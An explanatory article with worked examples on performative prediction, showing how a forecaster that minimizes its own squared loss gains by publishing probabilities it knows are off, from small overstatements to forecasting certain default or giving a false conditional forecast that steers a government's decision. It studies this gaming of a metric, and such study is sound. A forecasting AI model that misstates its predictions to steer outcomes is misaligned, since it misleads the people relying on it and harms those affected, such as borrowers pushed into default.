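# How a forecaster that minimizes its own prediction loss can make outcomes less variable: worked examples

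## Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast is performative if publishing it changes the probability of the event it concerns. For example, a video platform predicts that a visitor will like a clip, so it shows the clip at the top of the page. The visitor is then more likely to watch it, and the prediction comes true partly because the platform acted on it. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of research on such forecasts, uses this as an example of a self-fulfilling prediction. Its example of the opposite is a traffic service that reports an empty road, which drivers then fill.

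In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, argued that theory and statistics alone could never forecast the economy, because any forecast with enough authority and reach would set off economic activity that changed the outcome. He was concerned with whether a public forecast could be accurate at all. Incentives are a separate problem, which remains even if the forecaster understands its influence perfectly. A forecaster graded on how close the outcome lands to the forecast can earn a good grade either by predicting the event well or by influencing the event so that it is easier to predict.

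### Squared loss when the forecast has no influence

A forecaster publishes a probability p that an event will happen. The outcome y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The squared loss, also called the Brier score, is (p − y)², and lower is better. A forecast of 0.9 has a loss of 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't.

Suppose the true probability is 0.7 and nothing the forecaster publishes can alter it. Compare an honest report with an exaggerated one (the arithmetic is done here):

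- Reporting 0.7 gives an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21.
- Reporting 0.9 gives an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25.

Exaggerating lowers the forecaster's loss in the 70% of cases where the event happens, but raises it so much more in the other 30% that the average loss is 0.04 higher.

The same result holds for any true probability q. The expected loss from forecasting p is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to p² − 2pq + q. Its slope in p is 2(p − q), which is negative below q and positive above it, so the loss has its only minimum at p = q. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a paper on a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, contains the same result and gives the minimum loss, q(1 − q).

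That minimum is the variance of the outcome, which is 0.25 for a fair coin, 0.21 at q = 0.7, 0.09 at q = 0.9 and zero when the outcome is certain. The rest of the forecaster's loss is the squared gap between p and q. So even an honest, fully informed forecaster scores worse on coin flips than on sunrises. As long as q stays fixed, the forecaster can't change the variance part of the loss, and it doesn't affect which p is best to report.

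Squared loss is one of many scoring rules, which are formulas that assign a penalty to a forecast once the outcome is known. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can never lower their expected penalty by reporting something other than what they believe, and strictly proper if doing so always raises it. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) trace the idea to Brier, who in 1950 looked for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", and credit a 1956 paper by John McCarthy with the first clear statement of the general condition.

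Some sensible-looking rules fail this test, such as the plain distance between p and y, without the square. With a true probability of 0.7, an honest report of 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.42, while a report of 1 has an expected penalty of only 0.3 (also calculated here). A forecaster graded this way should round every probability to 0 or 1, an incentive that squaring the distance removes.

Let S(P, Q) be the expected penalty for report P when the outcome follows distribution Q. Waghmare and Ziegel's condition is then S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q). Both sides use the same Q, so the guarantee compares different reports under a single outcome distribution. It no longer holds if a different report would have changed that distribution. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) start from the observation that earlier work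 on scoring rules assumed forecasts don't affect the outcome.

### The response function

When the forecast can influence the event, the fixed probability q becomes a response function q(p), which gives the probability of the event once the forecaster has published p. If q(p) is constant, the forecast has no influence and everything above still holds.

The simplest response that isn't flat is a straight line. Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, use a response that mixes the forecast with a baseline. For an outcome that moves towards the forecast it comes to

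q(p) = (1 − a)b + ap.

Here a is the strength of the forecast's influence on the event, and b is the baseline probability, which holds when a = 0. At a = 0.2, the resulting probability is a weighted average, with a weight of 0.2 on the forecast and 0.8 on the baseline. If b = 0.75, a published forecast of 0.9 then raises the probability of the event to 0.78, and a forecast of 0.5 lowers it to 0.70. A negative a means that the outcome moves against the forecast, as when a road fills up because drivers expect it to be empty.

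With the straight-line response, publishing b leaves the probability at b. With other responses, a forecast that would have been right if unpublished is generally wrong once published. A response can also be curved, in which case its steepness varies with p and no single a describes it.

A deployed machine learning model makes many predictions about many people, who may respond by changing their characteristics as well as their outcomes. Describing this requires something more general than one probability for one event. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), a later version of the 2020 paper that founded the field, defines a distribution map D for this purpose. For each setting θ of the model's parameters, D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from deploying the model with those parameters. The response function is the special case in which the model is a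 single number p and the data are a single yes or no.

They then define the performative risk of a model as its expected loss on the data that it brings about:

PR(θ) = the expected value of ℓ(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θ),

where ℓ is the loss. The parameters θ occur twice, once in the loss and once in the distribution, and a change to the model works through both places at the same time. For a single forecast under squared loss, performative risk is the familiar expression with q(p) where q used to be: q(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − q(p))p².

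### Two meanings of a good forecast

When q is fixed, the honest forecast is also the forecast with the lowest expected loss, but the two can differ when q depends on the forecast through a response function.

A forecast p is self-fulfilling if it is correct after publication, so that q(p) = p. Oesterheld and colleagues use this as their standard of honesty because a forecaster who publishes such a number still believes it once it is public. The standard is also practical, because readers can use the number as it stands, whereas a forecast far from q(p) gives them little information about what will happen. Perdomo and colleagues call the corresponding notion for general models performative stability. A model is stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that the stable model produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such points to echo chambers, since data collected after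 deployment never provide a reason to change the model, even if a different model would do better once deployed.

The loss-minimizing forecast has the lowest performative risk, which is the expected loss when the forecast's own effect on the outcome is included. Perdomo and colleagues call this forecast the performative optimum. It is harder to recognise from data, because one generally can't tell from the outcomes that follow one forecast what would have followed another.

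By definition, the loss-minimizing forecast never has a higher loss than a self-fulfilling one, but the two can differ, as Perdomo and colleagues show with a biased coin. The coin has a visible mark X, either +1 or −1. The model forecasts heads with probability 1/2 + θX, and the coin then lands heads with probability 1/2 + μX + εθX, where μ measures how informative the mark is and ε measures how strongly the forecast influences the coin. The self-fulfilling (stable) forecast has θ = μ/(1 − ε), while the loss-minimizing forecast has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If the mark is informative, these are equal only when the forecast has no influence (ε = 0).

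Some numbers help here. Set μ and ε both to 0.2 and look at a coin marked +1. This is the straight-line response from before, with a = 0.2 and b = 0.75. The values are calculated here from the two formulas:

| | Published forecast p | Resulting probability q(p) | Expected squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-fulfilling | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.1875 |
| Loss-minimizing | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.1833 |

The loss-minimizing forecaster announces 83.3% for something that will happen 76.7% of the time, knows this, and gets the better score.

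Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide a model's performance into learning, which is fitting the data as they currently are, and steering, which is moving the data to a distribution that allows a smaller loss. In this example, the current state is the one produced by the self-fulfilling forecast of 0.75. If the coin stayed at 0.75, a forecast of 0.833 would have an expected loss of 0.1944, which is 0.0069 higher than that of the honest forecast. But the forecast of 0.833 moves the coin to 0.767, which reduces the expected loss by 0.0111 and leaves it 0.0042 lower than that of the honest forecast.

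That gain is small, but it doesn't depend on a specially chosen coin. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if one draws a smooth response function at random, under fairly mild conditions on the randomness, then with probability one no forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is both self-fulfilling and optimal under a given smooth, strictly proper scoring rule. Their theorem doesn't establish how far apart the self-fulfilling and optimal forecasts are in any given case, and the distance can be tiny.

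### The theorem of 1954

Morgenstern's argument suggested that a self-fulfilling forecast might not exist. Two papers published in 1954 answered him. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied a forecast of a market price, and Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, where voters may shift toward the predicted winner or the predicted loser. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished a private prediction, which has no effect because nobody hears it, from a public one. A public prediction can change events and still come true if the response is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

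For a single probability, a graph can show that a self-fulfilling forecast exists whenever the response is an unbroken curve. The graph is a square with the forecast p along the bottom and the resulting probability q(p) up the side, both running from 0 to 1. Self-fulfilling forecasts are the points where the curve meets the diagonal from the lower left corner to the upper right. The curve starts on or above the diagonal, since a probability cannot be below 0, and ends on or below it, since a probability cannot exceed 1. An unbroken curve must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere. Oesterheld and colleagues note that there is exactly one such point if the curve is also everywhere less steep than the diagonal. With the straight-line response and a between 0 and 1, that point is b.

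A correct public prediction may exist without anyone ever being able to make it. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the forecaster has to know the response function to find it, including how far the public will believe the forecast. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) also found, using a model of markets under uncertainty, that a statistically correct prediction may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

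The more important limit for a forecaster who minimizes loss is that the theorem concerns only whether the response meets the diagonal. The proof does not involve loss, so the theorem gives no reason to expect such a forecaster to choose the meeting point.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives an example in which a forecaster that is right on average has a much higher loss than one that minimizes its loss. The event follows the forecast almost exactly. Its probability is p + 0.01 for forecasts up to one half and p − 0.01 for forecasts above. Because the response is discontinuous at one half, the theorem does not apply, and no single number is self-fulfilling. A forecaster can still be right on average by randomizing evenly between one half and a number just above it, but its expected loss is then about 0.25, the highest that any forecast can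 produce here. Publishing 0 makes the event happen 1% of the time and publishing 1 makes it happen 99% of the time, and either forecast has an expected loss of only 0.01. A loss-minimizing forecaster would therefore turn a toss-up into a near-certainty, with the event almost sure to happen or almost sure not to, and both outcomes would score equally well. The example is extreme, since few events track a forecast this closely.

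## Why a small misstatement can lower the loss

Splitting the expected loss into two parts shows why a forecaster can lower that loss by misstating its forecast, even when the published forecast barely affects the event.

### Error and variance

Write m(p) for the mean of the outcome once the forecaster has published p, and v(p) for its variance. The gap between the forecast and the outcome y is the sum of p − m(p), which the choice of p settles, and m(p) − y, which is chance. Squaring this sum gives the squares of the two pieces plus a cross term. The cross term averages to zero because the chance piece does, so the expected squared loss is

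L(p) = (p − m(p))² + v(p).

Tsoy and colleagues prove this for yes-or-no events, call it the "Error-Uncertainty Tradeoff", and note that such decompositions hold for a large class of distributions. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) expands the loss for the previous section's biased coin the same way, by adding and subtracting the squared mean.

For a yes-or-no event, m(p) is the response function q(p), and v(p) is q(p)(1 − q(p)). If the forecast influences the outcome, both terms change with p, and the forecast that makes the error term zero may not minimize the sum.

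### The slope at an honest forecast

To see whether a small change in p lowers the loss, differentiate L. With a prime for the rate of change as p increases,

L′(p) = 2(p − m(p))(1 − m′(p)) + v′(p).

At a self-fulfilling forecast, p equals m(p), so the first term is zero and L′(p) = v′(p). The error term has no slope there because it is a square at its minimum. Misstating by 0.01 adds on the order of 0.0001 to the error term, and misstating by 0.001 adds on the order of 0.000001. The variance changes roughly in proportion to the misstatement. If v has a nonzero slope, a small enough misstatement in the right direction therefore lowers the variance by more than it raises the error term.

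For a yes-or-no event the slope is v′ = (1 − 2q)q′. The same slope follows from the difference between the forecaster's losses in the two outcomes. A forecaster that has published an honest 0.7 has a loss of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, a difference of 0.40. Each percentage point that the forecast adds to the event's probability therefore lowers the expected loss by 0.004. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, derives the slope as the strength of influence times the difference between the two scores.

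The slope is zero if the forecast has no influence at that point (q′ = 0), or if q = 1/2, where the forecaster has the same loss whether or not the event happens. But a zero slope doesn't guarantee that 1/2 is the best forecast, since the slope is also zero at a maximum. With the straight-line response and b = 1/2, the loss is 1/4 + (1 − 2a)(p − 1/2)², which is lowest at p = 1/2 if a is below 1/2 and highest there if a is above 1/2. The loss is also highest at 1/2 in Perdomo's example, where the event follows its forecast almost exactly.

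Forecasts of exactly 0 and 1 are a separate exception. If such a forecast is self-fulfilling, its loss is already zero, so no misstatement can lower it.

### An example with weak influence

Take a baseline of b = 0.7 and an influence of a = 0.1, so that q(p) = 0.7 + 0.1(p − 0.7). A forecast ten points too high raises the probability of the event by one point. These values are calculated here:

| Forecast p | Resulting probability q(p) | Error term | Variance term | Expected loss |
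|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.700 | 0.7000 | 0 | 0.210000 | 0.21000 |
| 0.710 | 0.7010 | 0.000081 | 0.209599 | 0.20968 |
| 0.725 | 0.7025 | 0.000506 | 0.208994 | 0.20950 |
| 0.750 | 0.7050 | 0.002025 | 0.207975 | 0.21000 |
| 0.800 | 0.7100 | 0.008100 | 0.205900 | 0.21400 |

The slope of the variance at the honest forecast is (1 − 1.4) × 0.1 = −0.04. Moving the forecast from 0.70 to 0.71 therefore reduces the variance by about 0.0004 and adds only 0.00008 to the error. The error grows with the square of the misstatement, so it soon offsets the reduction in variance. The loss is lowest at 0.725, and at 0.75 it is the same as at 0.70.

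The formulas of Tsoy and colleagues and of Chan, who use the same straight-line response, both give 0.725 as the best forecast. In the notation used here, the best forecast for a between 0 and 1/2 is

p = b + a(2b − 1)/(2 − 4a),

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. The forecaster overstates events that are more likely than not and understates the others. Its gain over the honest forecast, which Tsoy and colleagues also calculate, is a²(b − 1/2)²/(1 − 2a), or 0.0005 in the example.

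The gain depends on the square of a, so it is very small when influence is weak. With a = 0.01, the best forecast is about 0.702, which lowers the loss by about 0.000004 (calculated here). The slope argument shows that there is a gain, but not that the gain is worth having.

The misstatement can be more noticeable than the gain. In the example, the published number is 2.25 percentage points above the resulting probability. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for squared loss and a yes-or-no event, this gap is at most the steepest slope of the response times the forecast's distance from 1/2. Here that is 0.1 × 0.225 = 0.0225, so the example reaches the bound exactly. They also simulated 948 random linear responses with five possible outcomes, in which the forecast had far more influence on average than in this example. The loss-minimizing forecast differed from the resulting distribution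 by 0.10 on average, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of probabilities.

Chan's model includes audits, with an expected fine that grows smoothly from zero as the forecast moves away from the baseline probability. The fine reduces the misstatement, but even a very large fine of this type doesn't make honesty optimal unless the baseline probability is 0, 1/2 or 1. Both the fine and the error term have zero slope at the honest forecast, so they can't offset a slope in the variance. If the expected fine equals the square of the misstatement, the best forecast in the example falls from 0.725 to about 0.711 (calculated here from Chan's formula).

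### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write their division into learning and steering as an identity. Let φ be the model that produced the current data and θ the model that one is thinking of deploying. Write Risk(θ, D(φ)) for the expected loss of θ on the data that φ produced, a quantity that *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) calls the decoupled performative risk. Then

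PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

They call this a tautology because the two extra terms cancel. The first term on the right-hand side is the learning part, and the bracket is the steering part.

If the probability stayed at 0.7, a forecast of 0.725 would have an expected loss of 0.210625, which is 0.000625 higher than the loss of the honest forecast of 0.7. But steering lowers the loss by 0.001125, to 0.2095. The net gain over the honest forecast is 0.0005.

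The loss added by the misstatement and the loss removed by steering are both slightly larger here than in the table, where the error rises by 0.000506 and the variance falls by 0.001006. This is because steering also moves the event towards the exaggerated forecast, which reduces the error by 0.000119. So roughly a tenth of the reduction from steering comes from the outcome moving closer to the forecast, and the rest comes from the outcome becoming less variable.

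The share of an improvement that counts as steering depends on the starting point. In the same example, moving the forecast from 0.5 to 0.725 lowers the loss by 0.0405, of which 0.0304 is learning and 0.0101 is steering (also calculated here). Someone who saw only this move might reasonably conclude that the forecaster was getting better at prediction, and would be mostly right, because learning accounts for about three quarters of the reduction.

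### When the argument applies

The derivation assumes that the response is smooth near a self-fulfilling forecast and that this forecast isn't at the edge of the allowed range. Three other conditions matter more in practice.

The predictor has an incentive to misstate only if its objective includes the forecast's effect on the outcome. When it compares 0.7 with 0.725, it must evaluate 0.725 on the outcomes that follow a forecast of 0.725. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the incentive disappears if the predictor treats q as fixed while choosing p, even though q may change after publication. The best choice is then p = q, as it is for an event that the forecast can't influence.

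The timing of the evaluation can have the same effect. Tsoy and colleagues distinguish slow deployment, in which people adapt to a forecast before its score is determined, from rapid deployment, in which the forecast is scored before people adapt. A road service that keeps updating its congestion forecasts is an example of rapid deployment. If there is only one such forecast, the current probability minimizes the loss, but if there are two in a row, the first is generally biased again because it affects the outcomes that determine the second's score.

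A misstatement can lower the loss only if the forecast affects the variance of the outcome. Suppose a company forecasts its sales, and each extra unit in the forecast raises average sales by 0.1 units without changing their variance. Then v′ = 0 and the honest forecast is best, even though the forecast affects sales. Yes-or-no events rarely work like this, because their mean determines their variance.

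A forecaster can block the influence by forecasting separately for each way people might react. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses the example of forecasting Covid-19 cases with and without social distancing. If the forecast affects cases only through the decision about distancing, and nothing else affects both the decision and the cases, publishing it doesn't change either conditional probability. The paper proves that ordinary proper scoring rules can still fail to produce correct forecasts.

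Suppose the probability of an outbreak is 50% with distancing and 90% without, and the government picks whichever option has the lower forecast. An honest forecaster leads the government to choose distancing and has an expected loss of 0.25. A forecaster that reports 95% with distancing and 90% without leads the government to reject distancing and has an expected loss of 0.09. Its forecast for the chosen option is correct, and its false forecast for the other option is never tested. The forecaster can't change either conditional probability, but it lowers the variance of the outcome by changing which option the government chooses.

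Finally, the predictor must have information about its influence or be able to learn it. The sign of v′ shows whether to shift the forecast up or down, which is enough to lower the loss with a small enough misstatement. Finding the best forecast also requires the size of the influence. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) derive a general trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it.

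Comparing scores would be a very slow way to find the best forecast. In the example, the forecaster would need about 300,000 events at each of the forecasts 0.7 and 0.725 before the difference of 0.0005 was as large as its standard error (calculated here). Estimating how the event's frequency responds to the forecast is much quicker. A few hundred events at each of the forecasts 0 and 1 would show that the event happens about 63% of the time after a forecast of 0 and 73% after a forecast of 1, and the forecaster could then calculate the best forecast from the formula. Tsoy and colleagues simulated a predictor that begins this way, with four rounds of randomly chosen extreme forecasts and 100 observations per round. Its forecasts then quickly settled at the values they had derived for a predictor that knows its influence from the start.

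### A different trade-off from bias and variance in statistics

Statisticians also speak of a trade-off between bias and variance, but they mean the variance of an estimate, which is how much it would vary from sample to sample. They may accept some bias to reduce this variance. For example, after 7 successes in 10 trials, they might add an imaginary success and an imaginary failure and report 8/12, or about 0.667, instead of 0.7. The adjustment shrinks with more data, so 700 successes in 1,000 trials would give about 0.6996.

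The forecaster in the example with a = 0.1 knows both b and a, so it has no estimation variance to reduce. Publishing 0.725 lowers the variance of the event itself. Tsoy and colleagues make the same distinction and note that a fully informed forecaster could publish an unbiased forecast but does better by publishing a biased one.

More data don't remove this bias. In a version of their model where the forecaster's influence is known but the baseline has to be estimated from a sample, ignoring the influence can give a lower loss when the sample is small. As the sample grows, that advantage shrinks, and the expected loss of the forecaster that accounts for its influence approaches the loss of the biased optimum. The statistician's adjustment also moves 0.7 towards one half, whereas the forecaster's moves it away.

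## Credit scoring: forecasts that push the outcome towards themselves

In the previous section's example of weak influence, the best forecast was only 2.5 percentage points above the honest one. Stronger influence can move the best forecast to 0 or 1. Loan default is a common example of an event that moves towards its forecast. Perdomo and colleagues open their paper with a bank that estimates an elevated risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default even more likely.

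### A lender that sets interest rates from its forecast

Suppose a lender forecasts a default probability p and charges the interest rate r = r₀ + kp, where k measures how steeply the rate rises with the forecast. Suppose also that a borrower's probability of default rises in a straight line with the rate, so that q = d + sr. Putting the first formula into the second gives

q(p) = (d + sr₀) + skp.

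This is the straight-line response q(p) = (1 − a)b + ap, with a = sk. The forecast's influence, a, is how steeply the lender raises the rate with predicted risk, multiplied by how strongly the rate affects defaults. It is zero if the lender charges everybody the same rate or if the rate doesn't affect defaults.

The baseline b is the borrower's default probability at the interest rate that goes with an honest forecast, not at zero interest. A borrower with b = 0.7 already pays a high rate, and any effect of misstating the forecast is in addition to the effect of that rate.

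The assumption that a is positive is about interest rates and may not hold for other lending decisions. In the lending example of *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026), a bank decides only whether to grant a loan. The loan may lower the borrower's risk by providing cash or raise it by adding to their debts. In medicine, a high forecast can lower the risk it predicts, as when a high predicted risk of hospital readmission prompts preventive care (*When Predictions Shape Reality*, 2026).

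### When the best forecast is certainty

The forecast differs from the resulting probability by p − q = (1 − a)(p − b), so the error term is (1 − a)²(p − b)². The variance term is 1/4 − (q − 1/2)². Adding the two and differentiating gives the slope of the expected loss:

L′(p) = 2(1 − 2a)(p − 1/2) − 2(1 − a)(b − 1/2).

If a is below 1/2, the loss is lowest where this slope is zero, which is at

p* − 1/2 = (1 − a)(b − 1/2)/(1 − 2a).

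This is the same optimum as in the previous section, now measured from one half. The factor (1 − a)/(1 − 2a) shows how far the forecaster stretches the distance between the baseline and one half. A probability can't go below 0 or above 1, so the forecast stops there. It reaches one of these limits once the distance between b and 1/2 is at least (1/2 − a)/(1 − a). The table shows what this means for different strengths of influence (calculated here):

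| Influence a | Stretching factor | Best forecast is 0 if b is at most | Best forecast is 1 if b is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.13 | 0.056 | 0.944 |
| 0.20 | 1.33 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 0.30 | 1.75 | 0.214 | 0.786 |
| 0.40 | 3.00 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 0.45 | 5.50 | 0.409 | 0.591 |

At a = 1/2, the loss is a straight line in p that falls towards whichever end of the scale is nearer to b. When a is above 1/2, the loss curve bends downwards, so its lowest point is at an end, again the one nearer to b. The best forecast is therefore 0 or 1 for every borrower whose baseline isn't exactly one half. For a borrower at exactly one half, all forecasts are equally good if a = 1/2, and 0 and 1 tie for best if a is higher.

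The change comes at a = 1/2 because, as the forecast moves outwards, the error term grows with the square of 1 − a while the variance term shrinks with the square of a. The growth in error eventually exceeds the fall in variance if a is below 1/2, but never if a is above 1/2. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proves more generally that the performative risk is convex, meaning that its curve never bends downwards, as long as the strength of influence does not exceed a certain threshold. For squared loss and a straight-line response, this threshold is a = 1/2.

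Even a lender whose forecasts have little influence can minimize its loss by forecasting with certainty if the baseline risk is close to 0 or 1. With a = 0.1, a loss-minimizing lender would forecast a default risk of zero for a borrower whose baseline is 5%. The borrower then defaults with probability 4.5%, and the expected loss falls from 0.0475 to 0.045.

### Two borrowers

With a = 0.4, a lender that minimizes its expected loss treats two borrowers with baselines of 0.7 and 0.3 as follows (calculated here):

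| Borrower | Forecast p | Probability of default q(p) | Error term | Variance term | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.7, honest | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.2100 | 0.21 |
| b = 0.7, loss-minimizing | 1 | 0.82 | 0.0324 | 0.1476 | 0.18 |
| b = 0.3, honest | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.2100 | 0.21 |
| b = 0.3, loss-minimizing | 0 | 0.18 | 0.0324 | 0.1476 | 0.18 |

The lender forecasts that the riskier borrower will certainly default, and the resulting interest rate raises the probability of default from 70% to 82%. It forecasts that the safer borrower will certainly repay, and the lower rate reduces the probability of default from 30% to 18%. The lender's expected squared loss falls by 0.03 in both cases. Swapping the labels "default" and "repayment" and flipping the forecast to match leaves squared loss unchanged, so a forecast that harms a borrower can reduce the loss as much as one that helps.

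With 100 borrowers of each kind, the lender causes 12 extra defaults in one group and prevents 12 in the other. The overall default rate stays at 50%, as does the average forecast, so someone who compared only these averages would conclude that the forecasts were accurate. Checking each group separately reveals the error, since the lender was certain that everyone in one group would default, but 18% of them repay their loans.

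Comparing the lender's loss across groups wouldn't reveal the harm either. *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the difference in average loss between demographic groups as one measure of unfairness. If the borrowers with b = 0.7 belonged to one group and those with b = 0.3 to another, this difference would be zero under both the honest and the loss-minimizing forecasts.

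The effect on borrowers can also be far larger than the forecaster's gain. If a is 0.5 and two borrowers have baselines of 0.49 and 0.51, the best forecasts are 0 and 1, which lead to default probabilities of 24.5% and 75.5%. The gap between the borrowers grows from 2 percentage points to 51, while the forecaster's expected loss on each borrower falls only from 0.2499 to 0.245 (calculated here).

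These results assume that the probability of default changes linearly with the forecast over the whole range of forecasts. If the law caps interest rates and the lender reaches the cap at a forecast of 0.8, higher forecasts add to the error without raising the rate. For the borrower with b = 0.7 and a = 0.4, the best forecast is then 0.8 instead of 1, the probability of default is 74%, and the expected loss is 0.196 (also calculated here). Tsoy and colleagues defend the linear response as an approximation to other responses when influence is weak. That supports the small misstatements in the previous section better than it supports a jump from 0.7 to 1.

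### A coin, an expert and a drug

Three published examples are versions of this lending model with different stories attached.

In the biased coin example of Perdomo and colleagues, ε is the influence a, and a coin marked +1 has a baseline of 1/2 + μ/(1 − ε). The formula for p* then gives their optimum, θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). They also assume that ε is less than 1/2 − μ, which keeps the coin's probability below 1 for every θ between 0 and 1. This assumption also happens to keep the optimal forecast below 1, which it reaches exactly when ε = 1/2 − μ. The borrower with b = 0.7 and a = 0.4 corresponds to μ = 0.12 and ε = 0.4. These add up to 0.52, just over the limit of 1/2 that the assumption sets.

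Chan describes an expert whose forecast makes the true probability "drift" towards it. For example, a forecast of high inflation can lead people to buy early, which pushes prices up. Without the audits that Chan adds, the expert's best forecast is the p* derived above for a < 1/2.

Tsoy and colleagues code the two outcomes as −1/2 and +1/2, so their baseline is already measured from one half. Otherwise, their model for a single forecast and an outcome that moves towards it is the same. They apply it to a company that estimates how often its drug cures a disease. Patients who believe in the drug do better because of the placebo effect.

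With the numbers from the lending example, a company whose drug has a baseline cure rate of 70% minimizes its loss by announcing that the drug always works, which raises the actual rate to 82%. The same 12-point shift that added defaults in the lending example adds cures here. Tsoy and colleagues call this shift desirable, but add that exaggerated claims may make it harder to find the most effective drug. For example, a company whose drug had a 90% baseline would make the same announcement, so patients couldn't tell from the announcements which drug was better. The benefit also depends on the drug working more often than not. If its baseline cure rate is 30%, the company minimizes its loss by announcing that it never works, which lowers the actual rate to 18% (calculated here).

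Chan counts any report other than the original probability as manipulation but concedes that the distinction can be less clear in practice. If every possible forecast changes the probability, the expert can't avoid influencing the event. The question is then which influence is best for the people who rely on the forecast, and the squared loss doesn't measure that.

### How strong the influence is in practice

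An influence of a = 0.4 makes the arithmetic easy to follow, but it is probably much too high for most consumer credit. *Contract Terms, Employment Shocks, and Default in Credit Cards* (Castellanos, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) reports on a randomized trial with 144,000 holders of a Mexican credit card. For 26 months, the bank charged them randomly assigned annual interest rates of between 15% and 45%. Lowering the rate from 45% to 15% reduced default by 2.5 percentage points, compared with a base rate of 19%. On average, regulators at the Mexican central bank had predicted a reduction of 8.6 points.

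If a lender mapped forecasts from 0 to 1 linearly onto the trial's range of interest rates, a would be about 0.025. For a borrower with a baseline of 19%, the loss-minimizing forecast would then be 18.2%, and it would lower the expected loss by about 0.00006 compared with an honest forecast. Even if the regulators had been right, a would be 0.086 and the loss-minimizing forecast would be 15.8%. For a to reach 0.4, the interest rate would have to rise by 480 percentage points between a forecast of 0 and a forecast of 1, assuming that each additional point kept having the same effect on default (all calculated here).

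The trial found no effect of interest rates on default among the newest borrowers, although they defaulted about twice as often as long-standing customers. Losing a job affected default roughly seven times as much as the full change in the interest rate. Castellanos and colleagues attribute the difference to cash flow, since even a large change in the card's interest rate took less money from a household than unemployment did. By the same reasoning, a might be higher for loans whose payments take a large part of a household's budget, such as mortgages. Castellanos and colleagues also note that comparable earlier studies found larger effects of interest rates on default.

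A trial like this measures how borrowers respond to prices, but *a* also depends on how a lender's prices respond to its forecasts. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) know of no study that recorded a distribution map from real deployments. A lender trying to record one would learn only about the models it tried, and it might have to wait years to see who defaulted.

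### Accuracy and profit

One objection is that lenders want to make money and have no reason to care about squared loss for its own sake. The two borrowers show how much these aims can differ. Suppose the lender ignores its own funding costs, loses the whole loan in a default and tries to set prices so that it breaks even. With an honest forecast of 0.3, it asks for about 143 in repayment for every 100 lent, and it breaks even because 70% of such borrowers repay. With a loss-minimizing forecast of 0, it asks for only 100. Since 18% of the borrowers still default, it loses 18 for every 100 lent. A forecast of 1 means that the other borrower is certain to default, so no interest rate would let the lender break even. It would refuse the loan, and nobody would find out whether the forecast was right.

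The objection is correct about lenders as businesses. But a lender may get its forecasts from a team or outside company that it judges by accuracy, so the forecaster can aim to minimize squared loss even if the lender doesn't. A lender that kept losing money on supposedly safe borrowers would probably notice, though, and might start to treat a forecast of 0 as a risk of 18%. Its prices would then respond differently to the forecasts, which would change the response function. The model leaves this out because it holds the lender's pricing rule fixed.

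Mishler and Dalmasso (2022) point out in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* that predictors in consumer finance are often meant to reduce default, and that accuracy can also conflict with this goal. They cite their earlier work, in which optimizing a risk predictor for accuracy on observed outcomes made those outcomes worse. They recommend predicting what would happen under a specified decision, such as whether an applicant would default if the bank granted the loan. Kehrenberg and colleagues similarly suggest forecasting default separately for each interest rate. Both approaches specify what the forecaster has to predict, but it may still be able to influence which decision the bank makes, as in the earlier example of social distancing.

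### Influence on features and influence on outcomes

Applicants may also respond to a credit model by changing the information it uses. Kehrenberg and colleagues consider this a harder problem for the bank than the effect of interest rates, because it makes the patterns the model learned from past borrowers less reliable. But if applicants change only this information, and not their chance of repaying, the forecaster cannot make default less variable.

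The paper by Perdomo and colleagues opens with interest rates, but its credit scoring simulator, a benchmark in this field, models applicants who change their features to lower their predicted risk without changing whether they default. The simulator starts from real credit data with equal numbers of people who defaulted and people who didn't. Applicants can change some features, such as their number of open credit lines, but not others, such as their age. Each change carries a penalty that grows with the square of its size. An applicant's best response is to move each changeable feature from x to x − εθ, where θ is the model's weight on that feature and ε is larger when the penalty is smaller. For example, with a weight of 0.5 and ε = 2, every applicant lowers the feature by one unit.

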